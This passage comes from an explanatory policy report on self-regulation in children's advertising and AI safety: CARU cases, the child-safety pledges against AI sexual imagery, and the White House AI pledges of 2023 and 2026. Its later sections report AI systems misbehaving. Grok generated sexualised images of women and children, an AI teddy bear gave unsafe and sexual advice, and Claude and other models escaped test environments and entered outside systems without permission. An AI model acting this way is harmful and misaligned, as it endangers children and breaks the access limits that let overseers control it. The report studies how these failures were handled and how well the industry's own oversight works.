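| Dave & Buster's | "Free" video games required a $50 card | None |
| uCool | Commercial for a fighting game during children's programmes | Company dropped the commercial |
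| TikTok, under an earlier name | Children's privacy | FTC case and a record COPPA settlement for the time |
| HyperBeard | Advertising companies tracked children in its apps | $150,000 payment and deletion of the data |

HyperBeard made *KleptoCats* and other games about cartoon animals. During routine monitoring, CARU and a sister programme noticed that outside companies seemed to be collecting data through *KleptoCats*. BBB National Programs' *Formal Review 93.2019* describes how the two programmes tried repeatedly to reach HyperBeard, never got an answer and referred the company to the FTC. HyperBeard had posted notices that its games were not for children under 13. According to Mintz's *Tracking Kids Through Your App* (2020), the FTC decided that the games were clearly for children under 13.

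In the June 2020 settlement, the FTC set a penalty of $4 million but suspended most of it because HyperBeard could not pay. The FTC also publicly thanked CARU for the referral. HyperBeard had never agreed to follow CARU's guidelines, so the case is a clear example of a voluntary programme reaching a company outside it.

Contact from the regulator is sometimes enough to make a company cooperate. uCool advertised its game *Heroes Arena* during children's programmes, although Apple's App Store rated it 12+. The company declined to take part in CARU's review, so CARU referred the case to the FTC. Mondaq's *CARU Referral To FTC Leads To CARU Compliance* reports that after FTC staff contacted uCool, it joined the process, withdrew the commercial and agreed not to run later ones during children's programmes.

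Both known penalties came under COPPA, as one would expect, because the FTC enforces that law and not CARU's guidelines. COPPA made HyperBeard's tracking illegal, but it would be much harder to argue that a candy company broke the law by showing children with too many gummy bears. CARU's threat of referral is therefore probably strongest where its guidelines repeat a legal duty and weakest where they go beyond the law. The Dave & Buster's case, described in Mondaq's *CARU Refers Dave & Busters Inquiry To FTC*, falls somewhere in between, since a misleading claim that something is free can be illegal. Six referrals are too few to confirm this, and CARU has more reason to publicise those that led to action.

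### How much the cooperation proves

Deterrence could explain CARU's high rate of agreement. Companies know that a refusal may bring in the FTC, and uCool changed its mind as soon as the FTC became involved. CARU also does not simply approve whatever its funders do. Only 27 of its 150 formal food cases up to mid-2011 ended in the advertiser's favour.

But CARU chooses most of its cases, and it may choose companies that are likely to cooperate. Four of the ten recent decisions concerned mobile games based on SpongeBob, Bratz, LOL Surprise! and Disney characters. The companies that make these games depend on licences from well-known brands, which don't want trouble over children's privacy. An obscure developer without a licence to protect has less to lose by ignoring a letter from CARU. The changes CARU asks for are also often easy to make, especially when the advertisement has already stopped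 running.

The rate also leaves out every company that CARU never contacts. Around 2011 it had six lawyers and examined about 1,000 advertisements a month, a small number relative to all of American children's media. The gap is wider for apps. Reyes and colleagues found potential COPPA violations in more than 3,000 children's apps, while CARU's list for 2022 to 2024 includes decisions on four. A developer who knew those numbers would not worry much about facing a CARU decision.

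Companies that support CARU can still face FTC enforcement. The FTC reached a $10 million settlement with Disney, a CARU supporter, over COPPA violations. *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children's Privacy Actions*, published by Cybersecurity Law Report, describes the case and four others. It is unclear whether CARU had looked into the same practices.

Agreement in one case does not guarantee better conduct in the next, either. In 2003, 2004 and 2007, CARU objected to claims about the fruit content of the drink Sunny Delight. The brand changed hands after the first case, but the second and third involved the same owner. CARU did not mention the earlier cases in its 2007 decision.

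No independent audit of CARU's record appears to exist. Researchers have read its published decisions, but they cannot tell from these what CARU missed or whether companies kept their promises. An auditor would need to examine a random sample of children's advertisements and apps, including many from companies CARU had never contacted, and recheck the companies that had agreed to change. The FTC did something similar when it sent teenagers into shops to test whether they enforced age ratings.

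Without such an audit, nobody knows how much CARU has changed children's media as a whole. The evidence does indicate that it can get a company to change a particular advertisement or app, even if the company never joined anything.

### Guidance on AI

CARU has also begun to advise companies on newer technology. It first published guardrails for the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds such as those on Roblox. The guardrails are recommendations on building these worlds for children, advertising in them and following existing privacy law.

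In spring 2024, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) warned advertisers, brands, endorsers, developers, toy makers and others that its existing guidelines still apply when they use AI (BBB National Programs, *Warning*). For example, according to Kidscreen's *Children's advertising watchdog CARU takes aim at AI*, a company must get a parent's consent before its toy or website passes a child's personal information to an outside AI service.

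A longer document followed in October 2025. Companies that support CARU, from toy makers to streaming services, had spent 15 months working on it with CARU's staff, according to BBB National Programs (2025). The result, BBB National Programs' *Generative AI & Kids* (2025), is a "risk matrix" with eight categories:

| Risk | Example of the advice |
|---|---|
| Misleading advertising | Don't use AI to exaggerate what a product can do |
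| Influencers and endorsers | Tell children when they are talking to an AI character |
| Privacy | Don't let AI models train on children's data |
| Bias and unsafe use | Keep a human overseeing the system and test it for bias |
| Mental health and development | Avoid addictive designs and chatbots that mimic human interaction |
| Manipulation and overselling | Restrict advertising based on a child's behaviour |
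| Harmful content | Filter content by age and audit the filters |
| Lack of transparency | Remind users regularly that they are dealing with AI |

Some of this goes well beyond advertising. A company that followed the mental health advice might have to redesign its chatbot. But the matrix consists of "considerations and best practices", with nothing to sign and no duty to report. It may gain some force through CARU's cases. Mon (2025), in *CARU Releases a Risk Matrix for Using Generative AI with Kids*, expects CARU to use it to help decide which AI practices to pursue.

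CARU had already brought two such cases. KidGeni, a site that let children make pictures and stories with AI, had no privacy policy when CARU opened its inquiry and collected children's personal information without a parent's consent. KidGeni said it would comply, according to BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Finds KidGeni in Violation of COPPA* (2024). Buddy AI, a tutoring app for children under 12 that was downloaded 20 million times in a year, had similar problems with consent and notices but fixed them during the inquiry, according to BBB National Programs' *Following Children's Advertising Review Unit Inquiry, Buddy AI Comes into Compliance* (2025). In a third case, around the end of 2025, CARU cleared a baby monitor with an AI chip because the infants' data never left the device, according to Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims*.

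KidGeni built its service on technology from OpenAI and three other AI companies, and CARU could not tell whether KidGeni passed children's information on to them. CARU still addressed its recommendations only to KidGeni, because it normally deals with the company that sells to children. The company that built a general model is mostly responsible for any responses the model gives to children.

The matrix is nominally for any company "developing or deploying AI systems", and CARU applies its privacy guidelines to any online service that uses generative AI to collect personal information from children. In practice, most of the advice is for brands that market to children under 13. It fits general chatbots poorly, since their makers can say that young children are not supposed to use them. A letter from US senators published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) cites OpenAI's statement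 that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, even though its models power some AI toys. Similar notices did not help HyperBeard, but its games were full of cartoon cats and more clearly aimed at children. CARU's guidelines do not cover teenagers.

Google and Microsoft, which both make general chatbots, are among CARU's supporters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not on the list.

There is no public evidence that any company has adopted the matrix. The Toy Association's *CARU Publishes AI Safeguards to Protect Kids Online* (2025) told toy makers about it, but did not say that any had agreed to follow it. Companies that helped write it may well use it internally, but outsiders cannot check this unless the companies report it.

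BBB National Programs has acknowledged the gap around general chatbots. It moved the working group to its Center for Industry Self-Regulation and widened the group's scope to include chatbots, AI companions and teenagers. The Center's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* is supposed to bring together chatbot developers, consumer brands, mental health professionals and campaign groups. In May 2026 it was still inviting companies to join and had not listed any members or standards.

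## AI developers' child-safety pledges and the makers outside them

CARU's advice on AI did not include a pledge to sign. In 2024, though, many AI developers signed at least one of two pledges against sexual image abuse. One covers only children, while the other also covers intimate images of adults who have not consented.

### The two pledges

Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology, launched Safety by Design in April 2024. Thorn (2024) named nine companies at the launch, and the list later grew to 11. The signatories made nine promises about how they develop, release and maintain AI models, including keeping abuse material out of training data and testing whether a model can produce it. "Nudify" services use AI to undress people in photographs, and signatories also promised to remove those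 for images of children from their platforms and search results. Every signatory agreed to report on its progress.

The Biden administration announced the second pledge that September. Five developers promised to source training data responsibly, to test their models repeatedly for abusive output and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" (White House, 2024). Common Crawl, which supplies web data for training, made only the first promise. The announcement mentions Google and Meta only for steps they were taking on their own. It set no schedule for reporting.

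| Pledge signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Safety by Design only | Amazon, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Mistral AI, Stability AI |
| White House pledge only | Adobe, Cohere, Common Crawl |
| Neither (examples) | xAI, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs, Character.AI |

Some signatories had little to give up. Anthropic's models could not produce images or video in the first reporting year. Metaphysic made video for film studios, and only its own employees could use its models. Both resemble the confectionery companies that promised to stop advertising to children when they had hardly advertised to them before.

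Civitai had far more at stake because it runs a website where anyone can upload an image model for others to use. In *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* (2024), 404 Media complained that the signatories were themselves enabling the abuse. The criticism is fair for some of them, but it is also a reason to include them in the programme, provided they then change.

### What the signatories reported

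*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual report on all 11 companies, covers the year to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey or link to a report they had already published, as Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI did. Thorn did not audit the survey answers or the reports. It compared a company's promises with its actions only if the company agreed, and the gaps it lists are at Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral. The lack of a similar list for Google, Meta or OpenAI is therefore no evidence that they kept every promise.

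Civitai reported the most activity. Its filters caught 338,292 prompts for sexual content involving children. It confirmed 191 AI-generated abuse images and reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). It also took down 282 models that could produce this material and blocked 380 attempts to upload models built to produce it.

Civitai still did not test new models before hosting them, and it had not tested those already on its site. These included versions of an older image model that was the most popular with offenders in late 2024. Civitai said it lacked the hardware to test everything and expected to start a trial system later in 2025.

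Three companies had also been reporting every quarter, and Thorn (2025) summarises the results. In October 2024 Civitai and Metaphysic both reported no further progress and said they had other priorities. Metaphysic again reported no progress in January. Both companies still stayed on the list of signatories. Publishing this lack of progress was more candid than anything the chemical industry's association did in the early years of Responsible Care.

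Invoke's figures show how hard displacement is to detect. The company runs an online image generator and also offers a free version that people can run on their own computers. It had detected 73 abusive prompts in the online version by October 2024, 2,822 by January and 3,302 by April, so new detections fell from 2,749 between October and January to 480 between January and April. Its bans may have been working, or offenders may have moved to the downloadable version, where Invoke cannot monitor use.

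Mistral had no image model of its own and offered its users one from Black Forest Labs, which had signed neither pledge. Portnoff and Simpson note that Mistral had not yet confirmed what safeguards it used. A signatory can thus sell a product whose riskiest part comes from a company outside the pledge.

Thorn's own summary of the year, *Safety by Design* (2025), counts hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts as a success. It also calls model-hosting sites and search engines "untapped chokepoints" because they do not consistently check uploads or hide abusive tools. Almost no openly released model came with a reliable way to mark its images as AI-generated. Thorn has since written a more detailed safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, and argues that technical standards of this kind would make outside audits possible.

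### What the abuse figures measure

The ideal measure of the pledges' coverage would be the share of AI-generated abuse images made with signatories' models. NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the two organisations with the best data, do not break down their published totals that way.

The IWF counts material that its analysts find and assess. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images recorded in 2025, about 1 percent, were realistic AI images. It also reports 3,443 AI videos, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the combined total at 8,029, up 14 percent. Because almost none of the 2024 total was video, this implies that still images fell by about a third.

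The fall did not last. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images in the first six months of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says that children in the UK made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the same period, up from 397 in all of 2025, though some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

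NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure needs care because Amazon sent 1.1 million of those reports and later withdrew almost all of them. They were all about images and videos from the public web that Amazon had scanned before training its models. After human review, it concluded that 99.6 percent were false positives and only 4,376 showed real abuse material.

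Even specialists had trouble interpreting these reports. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that people had misread NCMEC's figures for early 2025 as a surge in AI-generated images, though none of Amazon's 380,000 reports involved such images. It said the reports all concerned known abuse images found in training data, but Amazon's later review suggests that most did not.

Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports for 2025, roughly six times the total for 2024. Only about 7,000 concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to make it from an uploaded file and a written prompt, and 145,000 concerned users who put an existing abuse file through an AI tool without a prompt. For 133,000, NCMEC could not tell how AI was used.

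These report counts depend heavily on which companies check for the material. A company that never checks produces no reports, while a signatory that scans billions of files can produce a million, so a count by company would tend to make careful companies look like the worst offenders. Companies also do poorly at labelling the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while the companies had marked just over 11,000.

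### Nudify services and downloadable models

No company whose main business is nudifying signed either pledge. Such a company would almost certainly have to close to keep the promises. The IWF says nudify tools are now widely available, and it has found subscription sites that sell access to AI models of particular children, some based on known victims.

These businesses still need app stores, search engines and advertising to find customers, and some of the companies that run those services did sign the pledges. Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* that in July 2026 the city attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps. Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026).

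Apple had signed neither pledge. Google had promised under Safety by Design to remove such services from its platforms, but the progress it reported on that promise concerned its search engine, not its app store. The promise covers services used on images of children. Google might argue that this excludes an app marketed for adults, but that defence would be weak unless the app could reliably refuse photographs of children.

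Meta told Thorn that it bans advertisements for nudify apps and screens for them mainly with automated tools, but advertisers evade the ban by setting up new web addresses. UltraViolet's *Sign the Letter to AGs*, a campaign page, cites a report that nearly 300 Meta advertisements led users to such apps. According to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the IWF also found AI-generated abuse material in advertisements on mainstream social media. If these reports are right, part of the problem is poor compliance by signatories, not just developers who haven't signed.

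Pledges are harder to apply to downloadable models, because once people have copied a model, its developer cannot monitor their use of it or take it back. Copies of models released before 2024 will stay in circulation whatever their developers have promised since. A pledge can affect later releases, and hosting sites such as Civitai can stop offering the old models, but neither removes copies people have already downloaded.

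### The Grok images

The largest documented case involved Elon Musk's company xAI, a well-known developer outside both pledges. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing clothes, adding bikinis or changing poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

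The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, made a broader estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, using AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, were sexualised. At that rate, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

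The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) gives the Center's estimate for sexualised images of children as 23,000. That would correspond to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low, and classification adds further error. The figure is also not directly comparable with the IWF's, because "sexualised" is a wider category than "illegal". Even a much lower figure would be very large for 11 days.

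On 9 January, X said it had limited image editing to paying users, but The Star reported that non-subscribers could still use it to undress people in photographs.

xAI had signed neither Safety by Design nor the White House pledge, although it had signed the broader Seoul commitments on severe AI risks. Both child-safety pledges call for testing models for abusive output, and a modest test would probably have exposed the problem, since users needed only to ask. But it doesn't follow that a signature would have prevented it. Nobody audits the signatories, and a company that wanted to keep the feature could have declined to sign for that very reason.

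The case does show that a count of signatories is a poor measure of coverage. Most of the best-known developers had signed Safety by Design, yet one company that had not signed still produced millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. The harm depended on a popular image tool built into a social network, and on the owner's willingness to leave it running.

### AI toys and companion chatbots

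Toys and companion chatbots raise other dangers, such as sexual conversation and unsafe advice. In 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four AI toys and talked with them. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear that parents could buy from FoloToy and that ran on an OpenAI model. It explained where to find knives and how to light matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail. Four toys are far too few to show how common such failures are.

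FoloToy had signed neither pledge, but its supplier OpenAI had signed both and suspended FoloToy for breaking its usage policies. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale later that month after what it called a safety review. OpenAI could therefore enforce its terms of use against a toy maker that no pledge covered, much as chemical manufacturers could impose standards on their distributors. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had tested the toy, and a toy maker that loses one supplier can look for another or run a downloadable model.

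Companion chatbots are made for continuing, often emotional, conversations with an AI character. One such service, Character.AI, had not signed either pledge. Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested it in 2025 with accounts registered to children. Adults posing as those children recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. The testers were looking for such interactions, so an ordinary child would not meet them at this rate, but the safeguards failed often when tested.

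These tests cannot show whether signatories make safer products. Kumma ran on a signatory's model, and Character.AI's makers had signed nothing, but nobody appears to have put the same questions to a large sample of both kinds of product. The pledges also cover sexual images in much more detail than chatbots that befriend children.

### What reached the makers outside

Law and gatekeepers have reached several of these companies, usually after the harm had begun. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it does not target the tools that make the images. Since May 2026, platforms, including X and the signatories alike, have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims have to know about this duty to use it, which may be why the FTC's *Understanding the Take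 It Down Act* (2026) advertises a briefing for librarians.

The Justice Department can act against sites whose owners would never sign a pledge. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes a seizure in June 2026. Payment companies can also cut off a site's income without its agreement. Cash App and Square told the White House in 2024 that they were curbing payments to businesses that produce or publish sexual image abuse. Like the console makers that required age ratings, payment companies can impose a rule on firms that reject it, although those firms can switch to another way of taking payment.

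Families' lawsuits probably did more than any pledge to change Character.AI. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, under pressure from the lawsuits and growing attention from regulators. California's law on companion chatbots took effect two months later. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, to remind known minors that they are talking to a machine, and to take steps to keep sexually explicit content from them. People harmed by a violation can sue.

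The UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child abuse material. It also plans to let approved bodies test whether models can produce it. The IWF welcomes both measures but points out that UK law does not require companies to test a model before releasing it. Testing before release is one of the main promises in Safety by Design, so for now it depends on companies choosing to make that promise and keeping it.

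Minnesota tried to ban nudification technology itself, and xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Grok's image feature but thinks xAI is right about the law. He contrasts the new law with an earlier Minnesota statute against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it covered only deliberate sharing without consent and had clear exemptions. The new law is not limited to images of children, and Masnick suggests that a narrow ban on AI-generated child abuse material might have survived.

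## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The Biden administration persuaded AI developers to make much broader promises in 2023 than in its 2024 pledge against sexual image abuse, covering risks from biased models to models that help people make biological weapons. Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after announcing Apple Intelligence.

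All 16 companies made essentially the same eight commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored the companies on each one.

| Commitment | Average score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
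| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate workers and citizens | 35% |

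A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The July version covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, and it listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as the benchmark. A company well behind the leaders could have signed that version and never built a model that it covered. When the eight companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

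The White House attached no penalties to the pledges and assigned nobody to check compliance. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues.

### Scoring 16 companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. Seven concern public reporting and three red-teaming. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They left out leaks and press reports, so each company largely controlled its own score.

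Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgements and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. They call this substantial agreement, though coin tosses would have matched about half the time. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. One indicator is whether a company protects children, which could mean blocking AI-generated abuse images or monitoring how small children use a chatbot.

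The average company met just over half of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 out of 30, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple met four, or 13 percent.

The pledge to protect model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues report 17 percent in their abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but their tables imply 23 percent. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in one version and full marks in the other. This probably also explains why the overall mean appears as both 52 and 53 percent. In both versions, most signatories had published nothing to show that they kept this pledge.

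The results for red-teaming are at least as worrying, because red-teaming is how a developer would find out that a model could help someone build a weapon. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce had published no evidence of it that satisfied the researchers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every kind of risk that the pledge lists. They were also the only companies to meet the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

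Some of the high scores mean little. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, but eight made no models that produce either. All 16 had reported what their models could do, which companies also do to advertise them. All 16 also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the Safety Institute. It is unclear whether any company shared information about risks there, and Wang and colleagues gave no points for doing so.

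### Why the first signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Apple, the last to join, had the lowest score. The companies most eager to join may have signed first and then kept their promises best.

Time to comply explains little of the gap between the two groups. The first group had about 17 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, and the second had about 15. Apple had only five months, which may partly explain its score.

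Inflection signed early but scored 37 percent, level with the weakest of the September group. The other six early signatories averaged 74 percent and were the six highest scorers. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Membership earned most of them a point because the researchers counted the Forum as a place where companies share information about risks. But one point out of 30 adds only about 3 percentage points, and the gap between Forum members and everyone else was 34 percentage points.

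Another possible explanation is that the commitments fit some companies poorly. Scale AI and Salesforce can hardly be blamed for not guarding the weights of advanced models if they mostly don't train any. But poor fit also gave companies unearned points, as it did on the commitment about AI-generated images. Without those two commitments, the first group averages about 68 percent on the remaining 23 indicators and the second about 40 percent, which widens the gap from 24 percentage points to 28. Poor fit on those two commitments therefore can't explain the gap. It may still matter elsewhere, since a company that builds on other firms' models also has less to red-team or report.

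Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the pledge's commitments, which seems the most likely explanation. The leading developers were already testing their models and publishing long technical reports about them, and the White House wrote the July version with their models in mind. If so, the gap comes mostly from selection, and the 69 percent includes much that these companies would have done anyway. The order of signing may also reflect whom officials approached first more than which companies were eager to sign.

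### What the scores leave out

A company that kept a commitment but published nothing about it scored zero, even though only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. This scoring is least reliable for the security of model weights, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief. A company could score zero there because its security was poor or because it sensibly kept its defences secret.

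The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for useful steps regardless of what else a company was doing. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and NCMEC, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material in messages. The researchers also could not check whether companies' internal practices matched their published descriptions.

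The researchers rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that these covered its AI systems. Meta said it had shared information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers had already counted this as public reporting.

Every indicator also carries the same weight, so a company could make up for having no outside red-teaming by supporting a training scheme for workers. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how much a company's promises reduced danger.

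The study also did not cover any company that had not signed, or score the signatories as they were before July 2023. Both would have been feasible, at least roughly. xAI, Midjourney and Mistral also publish documents about their models, which the researchers could have scored on the same 30 indicators. The pledge would look close to worthless if non-signatories of similar size had also met half of the indicators, and better if they had met a tenth, though selection could still account for some of the difference.

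Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as keeping them, set different requirements for different kinds of company, and let the public check whether signatories comply. For example, each signatory could publish a report six months after signing. They single out Anthropic's web page, which lists each of the company's voluntary commitments beside the steps it has taken, although the information is self-reported.

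### The accord of September 2026

The next broad White House pledge followed incidents in which AI models got into computer systems they were not supposed to access. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

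On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.) The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The text takes up a single page and says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
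2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. It contains no penalties and at first had no dates.

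Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) follows accounts in Semafor and Politico, which relied on unnamed sources. According to these accounts, it began when Zuckerberg spoke with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who helped gather support among the other guests before a White House lunch. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and government officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

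A company that drafts its own obligations has a reason to keep them light. The food companies that wrote their own nutrition criteria mostly went on advertising nutritionally poor food. None of the accord's four layers specifically mentions the security of model weights, on which Meta had scored zero in the earlier study. But the other companies may have found a competitor's draft easier to accept than a regulator's. The requirement for an outside auditor also goes further than anything in the 2023 pledge except red-teaming by outside experts.

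The accord is at least public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House had met the leading developers in August about a separate framework for frontier models and kept the result private, which annoyed smaller labs. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether companies are keeping the promises they made under that framework.

### Deadlines and outside auditors

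The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was responsible for following up on the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it also told AI companies to report incidents.

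On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed deadlines with them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, has replaced xAI on the list of signatories.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

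The 2026 deadlines are useful because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor and published a roadmap. The 2023 pledge contained nothing so easy to check. However, the wording of the 2026 pledge is loose. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House said the companies "will aim" to carry out the measures, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

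The auditors are the most promising part of the accord and also the easiest to weaken. Each company hires its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that certifiers have when the websites they approve pay them. The accord sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. The auditor may also be in place a month before the standards are, so it could start work with little to measure the company against. If the company writes undemanding standards, it can easily pass an honest audit.

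Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems, not emissions. The accord's wording is better on this point because it requires the auditor to assess whether the controls are working. For instance, an AI auditor would learn much more by trying to get a model out of its test environment and seeing whether the monitoring catches it than by only reading the company's procedures.

The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and the four layers do not require the company to publish them. Researchers will be able to record which companies hired an auditor, but they may never learn what the auditors found. A study like the one by Wang and colleagues would then show very high compliance with the accord by February, regardless of how good the companies' controls were.

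### Who signed each pledge

| Company | Joined the 2023 pledge | Score, end of 2024 | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | Signed |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | Signed |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | Signed |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | Signed |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | Did not sign |
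| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | Signed |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | Did not sign |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% or 47% | Did not sign |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | Did not sign |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | Did not sign |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | Did not sign |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | Did not sign |
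| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | Did not sign |
| xAI | Never | – | Signed |

Five companies signed both pledges. Their average score at the end of 2024 was 71 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the 11 that signed only the earlier one. Most of those 11 do not build frontier models, and the accord would require little of them, so the difference in scores does not necessarily mean that careful firms signed again and the rest dropped out.

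Microsoft and Amazon are the exceptions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord. Carelessness seems an unlikely reason for their companies' absence, since both had scored well above average on the earlier pledge. Both also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024, while Nvidia and xAI did not. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the signatories through the Forum. Microsoft and Amazon may therefore hear about the standards, and perhaps influence them, without having promised to follow them.

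xAI is the only newcomer. Given the Grok images, at least one developer with a poor safety record did sign. That is good for coverage if xAI now changes its practices. But the accord names cyber, biological and chemical dangers and says nothing specific about sexual images, so xAI could keep every promise in it and still allow that kind of abuse.

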